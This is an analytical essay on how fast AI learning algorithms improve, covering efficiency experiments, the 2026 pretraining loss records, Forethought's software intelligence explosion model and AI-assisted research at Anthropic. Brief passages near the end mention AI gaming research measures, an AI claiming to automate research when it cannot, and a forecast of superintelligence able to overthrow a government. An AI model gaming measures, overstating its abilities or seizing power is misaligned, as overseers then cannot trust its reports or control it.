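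Despite these problems, the catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon AI will be able to reproduce an existing ability with little computation. It is much less useful for predicting how soon AI will pass the brain, because that requires abilities that can't be learned from earlier models.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find which inventions produced the gains, because statistics from published models don't show this. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. One of these components was the optimiser, which decides how far to adjust each connection after an error. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost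 no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one. Forethought multiplies seven separate gains to estimate how far the brain is from the limit, so its total is too high if those gains overlap as much as these did.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test some inventions, so they used estimates from other research. These gave a factor of three for better data, two for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a large network for each word) and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by their own factor of 7.9 gives about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

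Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. The researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, then fitted a curve to each type. If C is the training computation in FLOP, the part of the loss that training can still remove is:

- **LSTM:** 39.7 / C^0.067
- **Transformer with 2017-style components:** 74.9 / C^0.089
- **Modern Transformer:** 86.2 / C^0.093

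The Transformers' lead over the LSTM grows with compute because their exponents are larger. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so improvements to Transformers since 2017 help about as much in a small run as in a large one.

We can use these curves to calculate how much computation an LSTM would need to match a 2017-style Transformer.

| Computation used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Computation an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
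|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4×10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6×10^19 | 60 |
| 10^20 | 2.8×10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3×10^25 | 1,300 |

In the experiments themselves, the modern Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a smaller lead of 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP, where these curves give about 130-fold.

Another gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide computation between network size and data. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into a bigger network. In 2022, DeepMind recommended increasing size and data about equally instead. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much computation this change saves, which gives a saving of close to nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3×10^22 and about 18-fold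 at 10^24. Small-scale experiments would therefore have given researchers little reason to switch.

To estimate the total gain since 2012, the researchers extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers with the 2020 recipe gives a factor of 352, the better balance of model size and data gives 3.7, and everything else they counted gives 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a log scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with scale.

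With training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the same period would have been much smaller, about 160-fold, or a factor of 1.6 per year. Based on the curves, the switch to a well-balanced Transformer accounts for a factor of about 62, and the other improvements account for a further factor of 2.6.

Some of the measured progress therefore needs no new ideas. If developers kept using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer but increased the computation at the historical rate, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It would remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary modern Transformer throughout.

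The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2×10^17 FLOP to train, so the researchers had to extrapolate their curves by almost five orders of magnitude. They found that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed.

The LSTM may also be better than it appears, because few people have searched for the best settings for large LSTMs. With the right settings, an older optimiser called SGD turned out to differ only slightly from a newer one called Adam at training Transformers, though researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. The experiments also covered only a handful of inventions, none later than 2023.

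The finding that gains grow with scale is better supported than the total, because the Transformer's lead was already growing within the range the researchers tested.

### Data and model design since 2019

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied a period when leading language models were already Transformers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models that learn from different text.

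Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion words or parts of words, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later datasets drew on the whole internet and used much better filters, including programs that predict which pages will help a model most. The two gains were mostly independent, so an older model also benefited from newer data.

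Byrnes's breakdown of progress gives a similar result. He roughly guesses that learning algorithms contributed a fivefold gain in the nanochat example, which works out to about 1.26 times a year. Patel and Han's figure for model design works out to 1.24 times a year.

Byrnes puts methods that let a model handle longer passages in a separate category. Compute-equivalent gains measure these methods poorly, because a method that lets a model process a whole computer program at once makes new tasks possible but may not reduce the model's loss on a short paragraph.

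Patel and Han make a similar point about model design, arguing that its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. As networks grow, chips run out of memory, and the corrections sent back through the layers can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. An invention that prevents these problems might save no computation in a run of 10^19 FLOP, yet a run of 10^26 FLOP might fail without it. This is a good reason not to treat the factor of 3.7 as the full value of six years of research on models.

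Data quality may also matter less at the frontier than in these tests, because a large network can learn from a great deal of mediocre text, while a small one has room for only the most useful text.

The rates in this table cover different things, so the differences between them aren't all disagreements.

| What improved | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
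| Language models, from published results | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Language models, from experiments and extended curves | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| The same, with training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Data for small language models | 2019–2025 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Design of small language models | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Learning algorithms in Byrnes's nanochat example | 2019–2026 | 5 | 1.3 |

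AI would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in about nine years if its learning algorithms improved by a steady factor of 2.8 a year, but would need more than 40 years at a factor of 1.24.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

All these estimates rely on small experiments or on models that developers have publicly described. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provided much more information about the frontier on 22 November 2026, when he published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that tracking loss is key to understanding AI progress and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

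OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically give the correct next piece of code a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

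METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

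Most of the earlier fall happened in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

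The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a rough way to convert loss into effective compute. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. A fall of 0.156 is about twice as large, so the 2026 rate would equal a roughly 90- to 760-fold increase in effective compute per year. The true figure may be higher, because under a scaling law each further fall of 0.08 takes a bigger increase in computation than the last.

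How much of this came from better algorithms depends on how much more training computation OpenAI used, which the company's chart doesn't show, though Raschka wishes it did. If OpenAI's training runs grew fivefold a year, as the industry's have, algorithms and data would have to account for a factor of about 18 to 150. If its runs grew 30-fold because the company was catching up, algorithms and data would have to account for a factor of only about 3 to 25.

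OpenAI may have been making up for lost time. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then quickly trained bigger models with computing power it already had.

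If gw is right, we should average the slow and fast periods together. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, METR's two lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year. By the same rough conversion, that corresponds to multiplying effective compute by four to seven each year. The industry's fivefold growth in computation could almost explain this by itself.

Anthropic's record fits this account fairly well. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December, and METR judged that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If a shared breakthrough had caused the acceleration, we might expect both companies' curves to bend by similar amounts. But the companies used different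 test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

Better data could also explain some of the fall. OpenAI tested its models on code, so a model trained on more code would probably have a lower loss even if its algorithm were no better. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains.

The measurements may also be slightly misleading. GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, though he notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small.

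A further puzzle is that general capability did not start improving faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR checked this using its own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra thinking time. Gains in that ability can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, and OpenAI's balance between those gains and reductions in loss has shifted over time.

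Capability growth accelerated earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* presents strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer looks at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, as did Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

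OpenAI's loss record therefore shows that pretraining is improving quickly again, but not that learning algorithms are improving seven times as fast as before. To test that, OpenAI would need to train its 2025 and 2026 algorithms on the same data with the same amount of computation, then publish both losses.

### Whether AI learns from less data

People's clearest advantage over AI is that they need much less language to learn. Most improvements in learning algorithms so far have reduced the computation needed rather than the data, and some have increased the data needed to reach the same performance.

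For example, switching from OpenAI's 2020 recipe to DeepMind's balance of network size and data raises training efficiency but lowers sample efficiency. With 10^24 FLOP, the 2020 recipe trains a network of about 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By DeepMind's formula, a balanced network can reach the same loss with about an eighteenth of the computation, but it needs roughly 840 billion tokens, six times as many.

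Developers have since gone much further in the same direction. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as DeepMind recommended for models of their size. This makes training less efficient, but it gives developers the same ability in a smaller network, which is cheaper to run.

The 12-fold gain from better data partly counts as better sample efficiency, since a model trained on more useful text can reach the same score after fewer words. But the learning algorithm itself may be no better than before, because the improvement is in the data. Filtering also has limits, because a developer who keeps only the best pages may have to repeat them dozens of times during training, and models trained that way do worse than models trained on a single pass through a larger amount of lower-quality text.

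Sample efficiency has improved quickly in at least one area, deep reinforcement learning. In 2021, Dorner measured how much experience these programs needed to reach a given level of performance, and found that their sample efficiency had doubled every 5 to 18 months, or grown by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year. Those rates are comparable to the gains in computational efficiency for language models. If the sample efficiency of language models improved that fast, they would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in 4 to 15 years.

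None of the yearly rates for language models directly measures improvement in how much they learn from a fixed amount of text. The BabyLM entries show that researchers can get models to learn much more from 100 million words when they try, but the competition is recent and its rules have changed, so its results don't yet give a reliable trend. Frontier developers have had less reason to try, because adding more text has usually been easier than getting models to learn more from the text they already had.

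## Whether algorithms can keep improving on fixed hardware

If an AI company could never get another chip, its researchers could still improve its software, but each improvement would probably be harder to find than the last. If AI did the research, every improvement would also give the company better researchers, or more of them. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper models this feedback loop to estimate how fast software could improve on fixed hardware, and for how long.

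### When each improvement speeds up the next

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with an imaginary laboratory where one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

If the second doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the laboratory gains researchers. The second doubling might instead take only three papers, with the number rising by half each time after that. It would then take a month and a half, and each later doubling would take three quarters as long as the one before. If this pattern continued forever, the software would become infinitely good after eight months, so the pattern has to break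 down at some point.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1. In the slowing laboratory r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7.

Davidson and Houlden's model also includes the computation that researchers need for experiments. It has two main formulas:

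- Research effort = L^α × C^(1−α)
- Growth rate of software ∝ (research effort)^λ / S^β

S is the level of software, L is the amount of AI labour and C is the computation available for experiments. C stays constant because hardware is fixed, while L rises in proportion to S. An improvement counts as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The exponent α is the relative importance of labour, which the paper puts at 0.5. λ is 0.6, which is below 1 because doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles progress. β measures how much harder improvements become to find, and is 0.25.

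When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.23. The growing difficulty divides it by 2^0.25, or 1.19. The next doubling therefore comes slightly faster. The paper combines the exponents into p = αλ, which captures the diminishing returns to parallel work, and r = αλ/β. Each doubling then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, that is 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3% less time.

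### Where the estimate of r comes from

Nobody can measure r for AI researchers that don't exist yet, so Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition research done by humans. Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of the number of researchers produced roughly 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
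|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Methods such as fine-tuning add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements will be gone by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. Doubling training efficiency frees compute to train a better model, which may help research more than a second copy of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that such a model is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use two. If they count only the gains from running AI with less compute, they get an r of 1 to 2 before allowing for fixed hardware.

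Epoch AI estimated a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition. Applying the same adjustments proportionally changes that range to about 0.7 to 2.1, so uncertainty in the initial estimate alone leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. Other fields don't settle the question either, as Forethought reports an r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

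Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and treat every value as equally likely on a log scale. This gives a probability of about 58% that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research.

### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

Software can't improve past its effective limit, however good the researchers are, so r has to reach zero there. The model assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling. If r starts at 1.2, it has to lose a sixth of its value to reach 1, so progress stops accelerating one-sixth of the way to the limit.

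Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that algorithms can become 11 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching their limit. About four of those would bring AI level with the brain, and the rest are gains they expect beyond it. On that estimate, progress would accelerate until algorithms had improved by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or 70-fold. If the brain's efficiency were the limit, acceleration would end after about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a fivefold improvement.

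| r at the start | Share of the distance covered before progress slows | Limit 11 orders of magnitude away | Limit at the brain, 4 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 7.9 | 2.9 |

If the brain were the limit, r would probably also start lower. The last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that software is now about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and will cover three of them by 2030. With the brain as the limit, today's software would be only about seven orders of magnitude away. Covering three of those seven would reduce r from 1.7 to 0.97, and progress would begin to slow as soon as AI took over the research.

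These figures rest on the simplest assumption, that r falls in a straight line, and Davidson and Houlden say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect it to speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because experiments still take computation and extra researchers get in each other's way.

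They ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years of ordinary progress within one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten. Ordinary progress includes the gains from more computation, which the paper assumes have been half of the total. Making three years of ordinary progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software improvement at the usual rate.

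At the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. The formula's peak rate of progress is only about 30% higher than the rate just after the jump, and the first year brings about 4.4 years of ordinary progress. If the limit is moved to the brain and r still starts at 1.2, the first year brings about 2.7 years of ordinary progress. By the end of that year, though, software would have covered two thirds of the distance to the brain's efficiency, and each doubling would take about two months, up from 11 days at the start. A ceiling at the brain would therefore limit the total improvement much more than it would slow the first year.

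Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers, especially the distance to the limit. The model may exaggerate the jump because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before AI can do all the research. When they modeled AI taking over the research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%, though they also used more optimistic values for r and the distance to the limit. The results barely changed when they allowed for the time needed to train each new AI model.

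### Experiments that need computation

A thousand researchers sharing one laptop would spend most of their time waiting for it. The model only partly accounts for this, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computation. In the model, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research effort, no matter how few chips there are.

Epoch AI disputes that assumption in a passage that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes. If labour and experiments are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, AI research can speed up only until it runs short of computation. Economists often write research effort in such cases as

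(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L and C both start at 1 and ρ is below zero for complements. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. If ρ is −0.2, the maximum is a 32-fold increase. Davidson and Houlden's formula is the case where ρ is zero and there is no maximum. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but says that inputs are often complements in other parts of the economy.

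Forethought's main reply is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If someone learned to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare it with every earlier result. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

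Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, thought they would work only 40% slower with a tenth of the computation. This gives some support to Forethought's view, but it is a guess about a tenfold cut. With 900 times as much labour on the same chips, each hour of labour would have a 900th of the computation it has now.

The replies are convincing for experiments that are still useful at a smaller scale. They are much less convincing for inventions that work only in very large training runs, and the history of language models suggests that these include some of the best.

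### Gains that needed larger training runs

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests of several inventions on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer reduces it 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale. Josephson estimates that inventions that need a lot of computation to show their benefits account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

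Researchers can miss such inventions if they work only with small models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, appeared in 2019. Its benefits weren't obvious at first because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory.

Davidson has objected that each generation of models uses up the extra computation, so the number of training runs at the largest scale hasn't grown, yet algorithms have kept improving. Josephson replies that smaller experiments have grown. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small beside a full training run, but it uses far more computation than researchers could have used a few years ago. On fixed hardware, these experiments would stop growing too.

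Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language-model training has doubled about every seven months as training runs have grown, but would have doubled only every 13 months if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. In its later analysis of data bottlenecks, Forethought says that if fixed computation halves the speed of progress, it would also halve r, which could easily prevent a software intelligence explosion.

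Davidson and Houlden had already multiplied r by 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware, so halving 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold, would probably count the same problem twice. The ratio of seven months to 13 is almost the same as 9/16, so the newer evidence supports their adjustment more than it justifies another one.

The 13-month figure may still be too optimistic, because nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The remaining 2.6-fold gain works out to only about one doubling every six years over the period Forethought uses, 2017 to 2025. Steady progress on fixed hardware would therefore depend on AI finding more inventions as important as the Transformer, and we can't estimate from one example how many there are.

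The same evidence can also raise the forecast. Forethought describes new pools of algorithms that open up as training runs grow. Researchers have had many years to explore the pool at 10^18 FLOP, but they have only just reached 10^27. If hardware stopped growing now, they would start with a nearly unexplored pool, and past progress on smaller runs would be a poor guide to what it contains. If hardware first grew enough to allow runs of 10^32 FLOP, they might find many algorithms that nobody could have noticed before.

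The low forecast is better supported for a company whose hardware has been fixed for years. If the hardware has only just stopped growing, the unexplored pool is a good reason to expect fast progress at first, but that pool would also run out.

### Data that no person could write

People can learn a new research method from one paper and a few conversations, whereas today's AI learned to use the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. It could therefore struggle with a method it had just invented. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". AI might match human researchers while using familiar methods, then fall behind after replacing those methods with better ones.

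AI could deal with this problem by writing its own tutorials and examples, but producing them takes computation, and text written by AI is often less useful for training than text written by people. Most of the problem would disappear if AI learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought doesn't expect that until late in a software intelligence explosion, so the problem would be worst at the start.

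Forethought also expects better data to become harder to make once AI passes the best human experts. It concludes that both problems will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The argument relies on the handicap staying the same at every step. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio between one doubling time and the next is indeed unchanged. But at the median values, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 4% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Since each new method could take AI further from anything people have written about, a growing handicap seems at least as likely as a constant one. A growing handicap would matter much less if r were 2 or 3.

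Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two AI researchers, doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Forethought expects it to last for several. But at Forethought's median values, progress accelerates for only 1.8 orders of magnitude and then continues at a falling rate, so the two sides disagree less about how long acceleration would last than their conclusions suggest. If the brain were the ceiling, the median case would fit Erdil and Barnett's view.

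### A new algorithm that needs little research

Byrnes expects progress on fixed hardware to come from one discovery rather than thousands of small improvements. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. He thinks a single training run might even go from one to the other within a week. *AI 2027* estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

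His first reason is that a learner that doesn't imitate people has to work out everything for itself, so anything that could stop it from passing human level would probably have stopped it much earlier. His second is that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which programmers could use if they got stuck. Finally, if the algorithm needs as little computation as he thinks, training it to adult level might take only a couple of weeks.

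Davidson and Houlden's model assumes smooth trends, and they say it leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach. Neither a shortage of chips nor a low value of r would prevent such an approach. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes largely from their dependence on data and computation, so it is weak evidence of how much work a brain-like algorithm would need.

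Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare when a technology could be very profitable. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for years, but he is forecasting how much work remains once people have noticed it.

On that question, the record is mixed:

- **Bitcoin:** The network was running within a few months of the paper that proposed it, and one pseudonymous programmer wrote most of the code.
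- **Go:** DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015. About 15 months later, a new version won 60 online games in a row against top players. The original paper had 20 authors, so the step took perhaps 25 person-years.
- **Image recognition:** Three researchers made the breakthrough with AlexNet in 2012. Networks passed a trained person's score on the same test in 2015, after hundreds of other researchers had worked on them.
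- **Nuclear energy:** Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and built the first reactor four years later. The first bomb came in 1945, after a project that employed more than 100,000 people.
- **Transformers:** Eight researchers introduced the design in 2017. Thousands of people and an enormous increase in computation turned it into the models that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

Go fits Byrnes's forecast well, but it is the easiest case, with exact rules and a clear winner, and DeepMind had plenty of computing power. Most of the work on nuclear weapons went into producing uranium and plutonium, so they may not be a fair comparison for software. The Transformer is closest to what Byrnes describes because it was a new general-purpose learning design, but it needed far more than 30 person-years. Byrnes replies that language models needed so much work because they are the wrong kind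 of algorithm.

Given the record, 30 person-years looks optimistic for a system that has to do everything a person can. The record doesn't rule it out, since nobody has ever had a working copy of the brain's algorithm to improve. Even a thousand person-years would take a large AI company only about a year, and much less time if AI did most of the work.

### AI research by AI in 2026

AI already does part of the work of improving algorithms. METR, the evaluator that analysed OpenAI's loss record, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

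The estimate of a twofold speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

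We can compare the central estimate with Davidson and Houlden's model. If overall progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. If half of ordinary progress comes from computation and that half didn't change, software progress must have become about 2.6 times as fast. The model's median is an eightfold speed-up in software progress once AI does all the research. By this rough calculation, Anthropic already has a substantial part of that speed-up, so full automation would bring a smaller jump than the model assumes.

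METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's hardware was still growing, so the study couldn't test whether research would run short of computation on a fixed number of chips.

Public AI models are also getting better at the skills that AI research needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these skills are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Epoch AI was more cautious in October, when it published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

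Evidence like this has changed some people's minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He notes that, by Anthropic's own measure, its models led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

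Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and the companies can measure whether a method lowers a model's loss. Many discoveries also combine existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that somebody could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. If AI is good at finding such combinations, it could discover useful algorithms much sooner.

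A reader objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that AI can't game. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that there are many good measures, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is a reasonable answer, but mathematics has another advantage over AI research. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas the only sure way to find out whether a training method works at 10^27 FLOP is to use something like 10^27 FLOP. On fixed hardware, AI could propose a million new methods but have enough computation to test only a few at full size.

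Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that software alone will bring an explosion lasting many orders of magnitude within three years. He puts the chance at 10–20% and thinks the evidence doesn't justify more (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks AI will probably automate all AI research in 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down.

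Erdil's estimate is the most relevant to a ceiling because he explicitly assumes a fixed pool of computation and roughly fixed external data. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. If he is right, AI would have to discover how to learn from less data while it still learned less efficiently than the people it had replaced.
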